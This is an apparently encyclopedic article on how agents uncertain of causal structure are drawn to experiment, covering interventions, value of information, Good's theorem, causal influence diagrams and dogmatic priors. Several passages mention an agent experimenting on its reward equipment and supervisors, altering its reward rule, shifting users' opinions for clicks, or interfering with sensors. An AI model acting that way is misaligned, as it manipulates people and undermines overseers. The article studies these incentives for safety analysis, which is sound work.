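# Incentives to experiment and manipulate when an agent is unsure of causal structure

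## What does it mean for an agent to be unsure which causal structure holds?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations, chooses actions and prefers some outcomes to others. To choose well, it has to know what its actions would cause, and it can't always learn this from a record of things that happen together. For example, it may have years of data on a factory, a patient or a market and still not know which quantities affect which others. An agent faces structural uncertainty when it doesn't know which causal graph, or which equations on that graph, describe the world. Acting on the world often resolves this uncertainty when further observation would not, so an agent with a long future ahead of it can have a reason to experiment, even if this means worse outcomes at first. Researchers in causal inference, reinforcement learning (the branch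 of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical reward) and AI safety have all studied the consequences of this incentive. AI safety researchers worry that an agent might experiment on the equipment that delivers its reward and the people who supervise it.

### Seeing and setting

A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows in which an arrow from X to Y means that changing X can change Y. The arrows form no loops. Each variable has a structural equation that gives its value as a function of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and random noise.

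Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, explain the notation with a burglar alarm, an example they adapt from Judea Pearl. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, and the alarm makes the security company call. Someone who hears the alarm should raise their credence in a burglar. Someone who switches the alarm on by hand should not, though they should expect the phone to ring all the same. The graph makes the difference exact, because it splits the joint probability into one factor for each variable given its parents:

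P(Burglar) · P(Earthquake) · P(Alarm | Burglar, Earthquake) · P(Call | Alarm)

We model hearing the alarm by conditioning this product on Alarm = on. We model switching it on, which Pearl writes do(Alarm = on), by deleting the alarm's factor and setting the alarm to "on" in the other factors. This removes the arrows into the alarm but keeps the arrows out of it.

Suppose a plant's output is high whenever a certain valve is open and low whenever the valve is shut. Under graph A, the valve causes the output. Under graph B, high upstream pressure, which the agent can't see, both opens the valve and raises the output, and the valve has no effect on output. If the valve is open on half of all days under A, and the pressure is high on half of all days under B, then both graphs give probability one half to "open and high" and one half to "shut and low". Because the graphs predict the same records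 equally well, an agent that starts with equal credence in each would still have equal credence after watching for a thousand more days.

Setting the valve, by contrast, can distinguish A from B. If the agent opens it by hand on a day chosen at random, the output will be high under A, but under B it depends on the pressure, which the agent has not changed, and is high only half the time. A low output rules out A. A high output raises the credence in A from 1/2 to 2/3, and five such days in a row raise it to 32/33. A single trial is enough if the agent waits until the valve is shut and the output is low, then opens the valve before the pressure has time to change. The output then rises under A and stays low under B.

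Real systems are noisier, so credences move less. In *Bayesian Causal Induction*, Ortega (2011) imagines a box with a green and a red light, where either green causes red or red causes green, and the effect matches its cause three-quarters of the time. Seeing both lights on leaves the credence in "green causes red" at 1/2. Switching the green light on and then seeing the red light on raises it to 3/5.

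### How many experiments it takes

One intervention was enough for the valve because the agent was considering only two graphs. An agent that can't rule out any graphs in advance has many more to consider. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2017) gives the count as 25 for three variables, 543 for four and 29,281 for five. The number of experiments needed grows much more slowly. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that if the experimenter can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, with the logarithm rounded down, are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary to identify the graph over N variables. An experimenter who can randomise only one variable at a time needs N − 1 experiments (for N above 2), which for a thousand variables means 999 experiments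 instead of 10.

In the proof, what an experiment reveals about a pair of variables depends on which of them it randomises. Randomising exactly one tests for an arrow from that variable to the other. Randomising neither tests whether an arrow joins them, but not its direction, and randomising both reveals nothing about the pair. Every pair needs one directional test, plus either a test for the presence of an arrow or a directional test the other way round. So with N variables, the experimenter randomises half of them, then half of each half, and so on. These log₂(N) rounds split every pair at least once, and one round of observing without randomising supplies any missing tests. Practical limits on joint interventions require more experiments. With 64 variables and at most eight randomised together, the paper's formula gives 19 experiments, compared with seven when there is no limit.

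Eberhardt and colleagues assume that each experiment reveals exactly which variables are independent of which, so a single experiment may consist of thousands of trials. They also assume that the system has no feedback loops, that the sample has no selection bias, and that no hidden variable causes two of the measured ones. Graph B violates the last assumption.

Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents*, dropped the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. They proved that to learn only the ancestral relations, meaning which variable influences which, directly or through others, the agent needs two experiments for every pair of variables, one that sets X and leaves Y free and another that sets Y and leaves X free. An agent at the plant that took every graph seriously would therefore have to force the output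 as well as the valve. Because one experiment can set many variables at once, roughly 2 log₂(N) experiments are enough to cover every pair. For the complete graph, hidden variables included, the paper gives cases in which any plan fixed in advance takes a number of experiments proportional to N. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) gives N experiments as both necessary and sufficient to learn the graph over the measured variables when there are hidden common causes, even if the experimenter chooses each experiment in light of the last. Eberhardt and colleagues had conjectured that 2 log₂(N) joint experiments would be enough with hidden common causes too, which now looks right for ancestry but too low for the full graph.

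### Histories, policies and mixtures

So far the experimenter has stood outside the system with nothing at stake. In the theory of reinforcement learning, the experimenter is an agent inside the system. At each step the agent takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history *h* is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that uses the history to pick the next action or to assign probabilities to the possible next actions. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each percept *e* after any history *h* and action *a*.

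The agent does not know the true environment. It has a class of candidates and a weight w(ν) for each, which is its credence that ν is the true one. The mixture ξ is the average of the candidates under the current weights:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

When a percept arrives, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that percept, and divides by the mixture's probability for it:

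w(ν | h, a, e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

This is Bayes' rule, and the new weights are the posterior. The value of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards the agent expects under ξ if it follows that policy. Everitt and Hutter concede that practical agents are rarely Bayesian in this strict sense, but they defend the idealisation by arguing that an intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to it.

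The action appears to the right of the bar in the update rule, so only the percept counts as evidence. Ortega (2014) argues in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* that an interactive agent must separate its actions from its observations in this way. If the agent in the plant opened the valve and then treated "the valve is open" as an observation, it would infer under graph B that the pressure was high. It would then expect high output under both graphs, so it could not use the result of its experiment to tell them apart.

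### Where the graph goes

These formulas don't include causal graphs. The simplest way to add them is to convert each graph, together with its equations, into an environment and take the mixture over all these environments. Graph A becomes an environment in which opening the valve yields high output with probability 1, and graph B becomes one in which it does so with probability 1/2. This representation is convenient because prediction and planning then need no causal vocabulary.

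Ignorance of a fixed fact and plain randomness look the same in any single forecast. With even credences, the mixture forecasts high output with probability 3/4 after the agent opens the valve, and so would a single environment in which valves of this kind work three times in four. The forecasts differ only after the agent has observed outcomes. One low output rules out graph A and lowers the mixture's forecast to 1/2, while the forecast for the unreliable valve stays at 3/4. The mixture also doesn't show whether the agent could ever learn which graph holds. If the agent cannot move the valve, A and B assign the same probability to every percept after every history, so they are the same environment for that agent.

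Everitt and Hutter represent this uncertainty within the causal graph. They draw a dashed arrow wherever the agent does not know the causal relationship, as shorthand for a hidden node that contains the unknown function. In the alarm example, the alarm depends on the burglar, the earthquake and a node f, whose value is the function that determines how the first two affect the alarm. The equation for the alarm is then known ("apply f"), and all uncertainty about the relationship is uncertainty about f. For a whole environment, they combine these hidden nodes into one unobserved root node μ, with arrows to every variable whose function the agent does not know and to every variable that has no other parents.

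For the plant, this gives a single diagram with arrows from pressure to valve, from pressure to output and from valve to output, plus a root node with two values. If the root is A, the valve's equation ignores the pressure and the output copies the valve. If the root is B, the valve and the output both copy the pressure. The agent can then learn which graph holds by ordinary inference about a hidden variable. The diagram can also show that a causal relationship may itself be open to change, which a plain mixture obscures. Once a function is a node, an arrow can run into it from the agent's action, and Everitt and Hutter use this to model an agent that alters the rule by which it receives reward.

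The root node is a parent of both one day's reward and the next day's, so the first can carry information about the second even when the states in between are known. The dashed shorthand hides this link by leaving the root undrawn, as the paper notes. In the plant, suppose that the agent opens the valve on Monday and again on Tuesday, and that the pressures on the two days are independent. Monday's low output still changes the forecast for Tuesday, because it rules out graph A. An experiment on Monday can be useful on Tuesday only through this link.

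Ortega raises a harder objection. Suppose we add a graph C, in which a controller opens the valve when the output rises. A diagram that covers both A and C needs arrows in both directions between valve and output, so it is no longer a causal graph. Ortega's example is a visitor who does not know whether the weather moves the barometer or the barometer moves the weather. One can draw a hypothesis node above the two variables, but the theory has no rule for inference on the resulting diagram. Structural equations do not solve this, because the hypothesis would determine which equations belong to the system, while inference can begin only when all the equations are in place. Ortega instead proposes a probability tree, which branches first on the hypothesis and then on the other variables. The order of those variables can differ between branches, so valve can come before output in one branch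 and after it in another. *Active learning of causal probability trees* (2022) describes such trees as strictly more general than causal graphs or structural equations, but notes that the drawing no longer shows independence between variables and that Pearl's calculus for working out the effects of interventions is not available.

The objection is probably weaker than it seems for agents that act over time. In Everitt and Hutter's basic graph, each state depends only on the previous state and the action, so arrows never run backwards in time. An unknown transition rule can therefore let the valve at noon affect the output at one o'clock, or the output at noon affect the valve at one o'clock. But the graph combines valve, pressure and output into a single "state" node, so it doesn't show how they affect one another, which is what the agent wanted to find out.

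Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, assign credences directly to models, each a complete set of structural equations, instead of using a root node. The outside factors, called the context, take new values each period from a distribution that the agent knows. When the agent sets X to x and then sees Y = y, it replaces X's equation in every model with the constant x, calculates how often each altered model would produce y across contexts, and updates its credences accordingly. In the plant example, the pressure belongs to the context and the choice between A and B is the choice of model, so this representation separates the randomness from the ignorance, which the mixture combined. It is also more detailed than a graph, because two models can have the same arrows but differ in how far the output rises. An agent can therefore be sure of the arrows while still learning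 the equations.

The scheme also covers an agent whose candidate models are all wrong. If every model with positive credence assigns probability zero to an observation, Bayes' rule divides by zero, and the simple mixture above leaves the update undefined. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent fallback credences for events that it had thought impossible.

Spreading credence over every possible causal graph takes a lot of numbers, since five variables already allow 29,281 graphs, even before the equations are specified. In three experiments, Bramley and colleagues found that human learners were generally better described as holding one graph at a time and making local changes to it than as spreading credence over all of them, though individuals varied a good deal. In *Causal Structure Learning*, Gonzalez-Soto, Feliciano-Avelino and colleagues (2020) use fewer numbers by giving each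 possible arrow its own credence, which takes at most 20 numbers for five variables. These separate credences can't represent how one arrow depends on another. If the agent knows that either the valve or the pressure drives the output, but not both, separate credences of 1/2 still put a probability of 1/4 on both driving it and 1/4 on neither. In the paper's test, on a simulated doctor choosing treatments, most credences changed sensibly, but the one for the arrow from disease to survival appeared to move the wrong way.

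However an agent represents its uncertainty about causal structure, it cannot learn which structure holds if its history never includes a test that distinguishes between them. Halpern and colleagues describe an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, convinced that the sun would not rise without it. The sun rises each day, as it would whether or not the belief were true, so Bayes' rule leaves the tribe's credences unchanged. Skipping the ritual once would refute the belief. But in the example, the tribe expects a payoff of 9 from a morning with the ritual and 0 from one without, and because it is already certain, it expects to learn nothing by skipping it.

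## When is it worth paying to find out?

The tribe has no doubt about what its ritual does, so it has no reason to skip it. An agent that does have doubts may gain from a test, depending on how much the answer is worth and what it must give up to run the test. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) gave decision theory a measure of what an answer is worth. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning something, minus the expected utility of choosing without learning it.

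Suppose the plant's upstream pressure has failed and will stay low. Opening the valve then yields a payoff of 1 under graph A, where the valve drives the output, and 0 under graph B, where the pressure does. The agent could instead spend the step on a routine job that yields s = 0.5 under either graph. If its credence in A is p = 0.05 and only one step remains, it should do the routine job. If someone first told it which graph holds, it would open the valve under A and do the routine job under B, for an expected payoff of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. Learning which graph holds is therefore worth 0.525 − 0.5 = 0.025 to the agent.

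Now suppose the agent can get only an old maintenance log, which has a 1/4 chance of raising its credence in A to 0.2 and a 3/4 chance of lowering it to 0. With one step left, opening the valve is better than the routine job only if the credence in A is above 0.5, so the agent will do the routine job whatever it finds in the log. The log is therefore worth nothing to the agent, even though reading it could quadruple the agent's credence in A. An agent gains from information only if some possible result would change a later choice, unless its designers have made it value information for its own sake.

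### Why free information cannot hurt on average

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, by proving that free information never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

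Suppose that an agent must choose an act *a*, whose utility U(a, H) depends on which hypothesis H is true. If it chooses now, it can expect

max over *a* of Σ_H P(H) · U(a, H)

If it first makes a free observation with possible results *e*, and then chooses the best act in light of the result, it can expect

Σ_e P(e) · [ max over *a* of Σ_H P(H | e) · U(a, H) ]

Because P(e) · P(H | e) is the joint probability P(H, e), the second expression equals

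Σ_e [ max over *a* of Σ_H P(H, e) · U(a, H) ]

Summing P(H, e) over all results gives P(H), so the first expression equals

max over *a* of Σ_e Σ_H P(H, e) · U(a, H)

Both expressions now add up the same terms. The agent that chooses without looking must use the same act for all results, while the agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result. A sum of maxima is never less than the maximum of the sum, so looking first is at least as good. The two are equal exactly when a single act is among the best after every possible result, as with the maintenance log.

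In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare an agent that looks before acting to a country that lets each of its states adopt the tax regime that gives that state the highest income. Total income can't be lower than under the best single regime, because any state could have adopted that regime. Similarly, an agent that has looked can still do what it would have done without looking.

### When free information does harm

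The proof is valid, so if free information does harm, one of the assumptions must be false. Information is free only if getting it takes no money, time or other resources and loses the agent no opportunities. The observation must also not change the payoffs, since the proof uses the same U(a, H) whether or not the agent has looked. The online note *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first find out who the villain is. The reader should decline, because knowing would spoil the novel. The equivalent in the plant would be a gauge that lets out some of the pressure it measures.

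The theorem can also fail if somebody has set the payoffs by predicting the agent's behaviour. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives another case, in which a psychologist works out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and puts a dollar in that one. A friend then offers you a note that names the box with the dollar in it and is 90% likely to be right. If you ignore the note, you can expect a dollar, but if you read and follow it, you can expect 90 cents. The argument relies on causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about.

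The agent also has to expect that it will later update by Bayes' rule and choose well by its present standards. Ahmed and Salow cite earlier work showing that the theorem can fail for agents that forget, think wishfully or take signals at face value. The agent in their own counterexample has none of these faults. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point to any of 60 positions, and you can judge its position only to within one place either side. If the hand is at 52, you learn from a glance only that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Two of these are odd, so your credence that the position is odd rises to 2/3, although it is even. If the position is odd, you become equally confident that it is even. Suppose you can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or on even that returns a dollar if it wins. You would buy neither before looking, but after looking you would always buy the losing bet.

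This case depends on the disputed claim that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they received. Ahmed and Salow admit that the claim isn't obvious and argue only that a supposed platitude should not depend on the claim being false. The problem doesn't arise for the history-based agents described earlier, because they receive exactly one percept at each step and condition on exactly that percept.

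*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's theorem to agents that use Richard Jeffrey's rule to shift their credences without becoming certain of anything. But the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise credences, such as an agent that can say only that its credence in graph A lies somewhere between 1% and 20%. Bradley and Steele show this in *Can free evidence be bad?* under the plausible existing decision theories for such agents.

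### The price of an experiment

Opening the valve is not free, because the agent gives up a step of the routine job. Halpern and colleagues weigh this kind of cost against what the agent expects to learn. Write w(M) for the agent's credence in causal model M, π(u) for the probability of the outside context *u*, and g for the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that the agent gives to a reward one step later. The value of an action *a* is then

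Val(a, w) = Σ w(M) · π(u) · [ Util(a, M, u) + g · max Val(a′, w′) ]

The sum is over all models and contexts. Util(*a*, *M*, *u*) is the immediate utility of action *a*, and *w′* is the credences the agent would have after seeing what *a* produces under *M* and *u*. The maximum is over the agent's next action *a′*. The value of an intervention is therefore its immediate utility plus the discounted value of choosing again with updated beliefs.

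Good's argument applies to the second term. In this model the true causal structure never changes and each period has a fresh context, so today's action doesn't change tomorrow's options. Better information can then only raise the expected value of tomorrow's choice, by the agent's present credences. An experiment can be a bad idea only because of the value the agent gives up in the period when it experiments.

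In the plant, a single opening of the valve reveals the graph. If the answer is A, the agent earns 1 on this step and every later one, which is worth 1/(1 − g) in total. If the answer is B, it earns 0 on this step and then returns to the routine job, which is worth g·s/(1 − g). Doing the routine job forever is worth s/(1 − g). Testing is better when

p/(1 − g) + (1 − p) · g·s/(1 − g) > s/(1 − g)

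Multiplying by (1 − g) and solving for p gives the break-even credence:

p > s(1 − g) / (1 − gs)

With s = 0.5 and g = 0.9, the agent should test when its credence in A is above about 9.1%. If g rises to 0.99, this break-even credence falls to about 1%. The table gives the break-even credence for other values.

| Discount factor g | Routine pays 0.1 | Routine pays 0.5 | Routine pays 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
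| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 9.1% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.11% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.999 | 0.011% | 0.10% | 0.89% |

A patient agent should test even hypotheses that it thinks are probably false. The expected loss from a failed test, (1 − p)·s, comes once, while the benefit of knowing the graph comes at every step. When p is below s, the expected benefit totals p(1 − s)/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor. With p = 0.05 and s = 0.5, the expected loss is 0.475, and the expected benefit is 0.25 if g = 0.9 but 2.5 if g = 0.99. For any credence above zero, the test is worthwhile if g is close enough to 1. The higher the reward from the routine job, the closer to 1 g has to be.

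The routine job reveals nothing about the valve, so an agent willing to test tomorrow does better to test today and start benefiting sooner.

The maintenance log, which was worthless with one step left, can now be valuable. At g = 0.9, an agent with a 5% credence in A would not test. If the log raised that credence to 20%, the agent would test, because testing would be worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, compared with 5 for the routine job. There is a 1/4 chance of this, so reading the log is worth (5.6 − 5) / 4 = 0.15. Passive evidence can be valuable because it prompts an experiment, even if it could never change the agent's long-run behavior by itself.

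The formula assumes that one test settles the question and that the routine job is still available afterwards. If the test were noisy, the agent might have to run it several times, and the break-even credence would be higher.

### When beliefs stop changing

An agent that follows the value equation can still end up with false beliefs that it never corrects. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a steady state, a pair consisting of the agent's beliefs and an action. The action must be optimal given the beliefs, and the observations that the true model produces after the action must leave those beliefs unchanged in every context that can occur. Because its beliefs stay the same, the agent repeats the action indefinitely.

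The tribe's ritual is a steady state. More patience wouldn't end the ritual, because an agent with zero credence in the truth is below the break-even credence at every discount factor.

The paper contrasts the tribe with a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. In the governor's model, a bounty makes people hunt snakes, and hunting reduces the snake population from 1 to 0. He has not considered that people might breed snakes to collect the bounty. Each unit of the snake population lowers his utility by 2 and the bounty lowers it by 1, so he expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. He introduces the bounty, the population rises to 2 and his utility is −5. This outcome had probability zero in his model, so he turns to his fallback credences, adopts the true model and withdraws the bounty.

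The governor was as certain as the tribe and saw no more value in exploring. He learned the truth because the action he thought best happened to expose his mistake, while the action the tribe thought best did not expose theirs. Both chose by immediate payoff alone, although Halpern and colleagues also sketch an agent that assigns a value to unforeseen outcomes.

An agent can make this kind of error without being certain. Suppose that graph A is true, and that the agent in the plant has a 5% credence in it and a discount factor of 0.9. Given its credences, the routine job is the right choice. But doing it teaches the agent nothing about the valve, so the agent keeps choosing it and gets 0.5 less at every step than it could have.

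Halpern and colleagues prove that if the context never varies and the agent gives some credence to the true model, its behaviour always reaches a steady state. This is because each change of belief then rules out at least one model, and there are only finitely many models. The agent may reach that state before it has ruled out all the false ones, as in the plant example.

When contexts are random, the agent may keep choosing an action that is worse in the short run because it expects to learn from it, even though it never will. For example, the agent might pay a small fee each day to read a meter that it believes works on a random half of all days, when the meter is broken and always gives a blank reading. All of the agent's models assign the same probability to a blank reading, so seeing one doesn't change its credences, and it pays again the next day.

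An agent may also never settle on one action. In the paper's third example, an agent chooses between right and left. Under one of its models, right pays off three times in four and left pays off half the time. Under the other, these rates are reversed. Each action actually pays off half the time. If the agent stuck with right, the results would increasingly favour the model in which right pays off half the time, and under that model left is better. The same thing would happen if it stuck with left, so it switches between them forever.

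### Reading incentives off a diagram

The break-even formula needs exact payoffs and credences, which someone designing or checking an agent may not have. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how much can be inferred from a graph's arrows alone. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also have decision nodes, which the agent sets, and utility nodes, whose sum it tries to maximise. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent sees the variable before choosing.

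A variable X has value of information if seeing it before the decision would raise the best expected utility the agent can achieve. The definition covers only variables that the decision does not affect, since the agent can't see the effects of a choice before making it. For X to have value of information, information must be able to flow from X to some utility that the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent sees. Information flows along a path, whichever way its arrows point, unless a variable between its ends blocks it. A variable that two of the path's arrows point into blocks the path unless the agent sees that variable or one of its effects. Any other variable between the ends blocks the path if the agent sees it.

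A variable X has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how X responds to its causes. To test for this, we delete the arrows into the decision that carry no useful information, then look for a directed path from X to a utility.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, illustrates both criteria with a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system observes a step count but not the user's physical activity. Knowing the activity would help it, but an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count would add nothing. The system would also benefit from controlling the activity, which affects fitness directly, and the tracker's firmware, because a more accurate step count would lead to better recommendations. The paper calls the first an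 incentive for direct control and the second an incentive for information.

An agent can have value of control for variables it cannot change. Everitt, Carey and colleagues therefore define a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive, for variables that the agent's decision can influence. Suppose that X took the value that some other decision would have given it, while everything else still responded to the decision the agent actually made. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if this would change expected utility under every optimal policy. The criterion is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. A recommender rewarded for clicks has such a path through the user's opinions, because the posts it shows can change those opinions, which affect the clicks. It also has value of control for the opinions the user held beforehand, but no instrumental control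 incentive on them, because its posts come too late to change them.

### Applying the criteria to the unknown graph

The earlier paper represents an unknown causal relationship by a hidden node, much like Everitt and Hutter's root node. In the plant, this "which graph" node and the agent's decision both have arrows to the output, which determines the pay. The agent doesn't see the hidden node, so there is no arrow from it to the decision.

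The path from "which graph" to pay is open, so the diagram permits value of information, such as the 0.025 calculated above. The path is also directed, so there can be value of control. If the agent could make graph A true, it would earn 1 on the last step instead of 0.5. But no arrow runs from the decision to "which graph", so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that node. In a single decision, the agent can't learn which graph is true either.

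An experiment needs a second decision, but the 2021 theorems cover only settings with one. We can still apply them by fixing a policy for the second decision and treating that decision as an ordinary variable. The first decision affects the first output, which the agent sees before making its second decision, and the second decision affects later pay. This puts the first output on a directed path from the first decision to later pay, so the diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on it even if the agent earns nothing from that output. The agent may want to influence the output for the information it carries about the graph.

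If the agent can also rebuild the plant, the modeller has to add an arrow from the decision to the "which graph" node. This creates a path from the decision through that node to pay, so the agent may have an incentive to make A true instead of finding out whether it already is.

These results identify the incentives a diagram permits, but the agent may not have all of them. The diagram of the plant is the same whether the agent's credence in A is 0, 1% or 20%, and whether the routine job yields 0.5 or 1.2. If the job yielded 1.2, nothing about the valve would be worth knowing. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues suggest, by analogy with a known result about statistical dependence, that almost all probabilities consistent with a diagram would probably produce the incentives it permits. This looks doubtful for value of information, because information that shifts credences too little to change any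 choice is worth nothing, and, as with the maintenance log, this remains true if the probabilities are slightly different.

The modeller also has to know the diagram. A "which graph" node can represent the agent's uncertainty, but the modeller still has to list the agent's hypotheses, specify what each one implies and draw every arrow any of them needs. Everitt, Carey and colleagues reply that many of the arrows follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. This reply is more convincing for arrows that show how a program computes its reward than for arrows that show what the agent can affect once it acts in the world.

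To predict an agent's behaviour, we need the causal arrows it believes in, which may not be the real ones. The tribe performs its ritual only to control the sunrise. But a true diagram of the tribe's situation has no arrow from the ritual to the sunrise, so the criterion finds no incentive to control the sunrise.

A modeller who is unsure of the structure can repeat the analysis on several candidate diagrams, as the 2019 paper recommends. If an incentive appears in none of them, the modeller can rule it out only if one of the diagrams is correct. If every candidate omits a real arrow from the agent's actions to a sensor, the modeller will conclude that the agent has no incentive to interfere with that sensor when it may well have one.

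## Does a Bayesian agent ever stop experimenting?

The agent in the plant could learn which graph holds by opening the valve once, but most experiments are less conclusive. A valve that does nothing today may start working after next month's repairs, so a failed test can leave open hypotheses under which a later test would succeed. Whether the agent keeps testing depends on the standard its designers built it to meet. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected discounted reward under its own credences, taking the value of future learning into account, and it can eventually stop testing for good. An agent has to keep testing if it must eventually do as well as possible in every environment it considers, and this is dangerous for the agent itself.

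### A valve that may start working later

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how a Bayes-optimal agent stops experimenting. In a version adapted to the plant, the routine job gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Opening the valve gives 0 before some step *i* and 1 from then on, and the agent doesn't know *i*. It assigns credence 1/2 to the valve never working and 1/(2(*i*+1)(*i*+2)) to each possible starting step, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2 and so on. The discount factor is 0.9, and the paper rescales values so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 and the routine job is worth 0.5.

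Consider a plan to open the valve once at step 0 and, if it fails, do the routine job for good. The plan is worth

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

Never testing is worth only 0.5, so an agent that never tested would not be Bayes-optimal.

Now suppose that the agent opens the valve at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later starting steps had a total prior credence of 1/204, against 1/2 for "never", so after Bayes' rule the agent has credence 1/103 that the valve will work at some point and 102/103 that it never will. Even if we assume, generously, that in all the remaining cases the next test succeeds and the valve pays 1 from then on, another test is worth at most

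102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent goes back to the routine job. It learns nothing about the valve there, so it never tests again.

The agent would stop much sooner. After a failure at step *t*, its credence that the valve will ever work is 1/(*t*+3), and the generous bound drops below 0.5 once this credence is under 1/11, the break-even credence calculated earlier for the same payoffs. A failure at step 9 or later therefore ends the experiments for good. If the failure comes at step 9, the agent stops with a credence of 1/12 that the valve will ever work. If the valve starts working at step 500, the agent never finds out and gets half of what it could have had from then on.

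### Priors that forbid experiment

How much a Bayes-optimal agent experiments depends on its prior, the credences it starts with. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that with some priors it hardly experiments at all. Their result concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a Bayes-optimal agent that gives some credence to every computable environment (roughly, every environment whose probabilities a program could calculate). So AIXI always gives the truth some credence if the truth is computable, unlike the tribe with its dawn ritual, which gave it none.

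Pick any computable policy π, such as always doing the routine job, and let ξ be an ordinary mixture over all computable environments. Then add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever once the agent departs from π. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation can move credence from one to the other. Their shares stay at 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ. Departing from π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore sticks to π for as long as it expects π to be worth more than ε.

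Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure from its routine will lead to zero reward forever, so it won't depart from a routine worth more than 0.01. If the routine is good, the agent can be much less certain and still stick to it. For a routine worth 0.5, any credence above 1/2 in that outcome will keep the agent from departing.

A learner that only observes would overcome this kind of bias. Every ordinary environment keeps ε/2 of its old weight, which is 0.5% if ε = 0.01, and a modest amount of data can make up a factor of 200. The thesis *AIXIjs* (2017) states that a passive Bayesian learner with enough data can overcome any bias in a prior that rules nothing out, but an acting agent may never do so. The acting agent chooses its own data, and under a dogmatic prior it never chooses the data that would count against the dogma.

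The losses can be large. Leike and Hutter imagine an agent that earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right, it follows that policy and does worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next reward doesn't have this problem, because expected later losses don't affect its choices. Bayes-optimal agents also do well if they are certain that they can get from any state to any other, can see which state they are in, and look further and further ahead over time. Their value in such environments approaches the best attainable.

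Dogmatic priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter regard them as unnatural. But they have no criterion for identifying natural priors, and they report that an earlier attempt to find one failed. Leike (2016) concludes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that measures of optimality that depend on the prior are "entirely subjective".

### Agents that may never stop

A standard of success that ignores the agent's credences would avoid this problem. A policy π is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment ν of the class, the gap between the best attainable value and the value of π tends to zero as the history *h* grows:

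V*_ν(h) − V^π_ν(h) → 0

The best attainable value here is the best from the present history onwards, so past mistakes don't count. An agent in a trap, a situation where it can never regain the options it had before, may satisfy the definition because every other policy would do just as badly from there.

Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to approach 0 with probability 1, while weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of the gap's average over time. Suppose one lever pays out two times in three and another pays out one time in three. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent must pull the better lever in a share of steps that approaches 1, but it may still be certain to pull the worse one on occasional steps. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, the probability of pulling the better lever on a given step must approach 1.

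Bayes-optimal agents in general fail to meet even the weak version of the standard, as the example of the valve that starts working at step 500 shows. Researchers have proposed several agents that meet some version of it by exploring more, three of which are relevant here.

Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the agent's current credences, acts as if it were the true one for a period called the effective horizon, and then draws again. This period is long enough to contain most of the weight that the agent gives to future reward. In the valve example, after the failure at step 100, the chance of drawing an environment in which the valve already works rises towards 1/103 and stays near it until the next test. A Thompson sampler is therefore certain to open the valve again after this failure and every later one, though tests become rarer with each failure.

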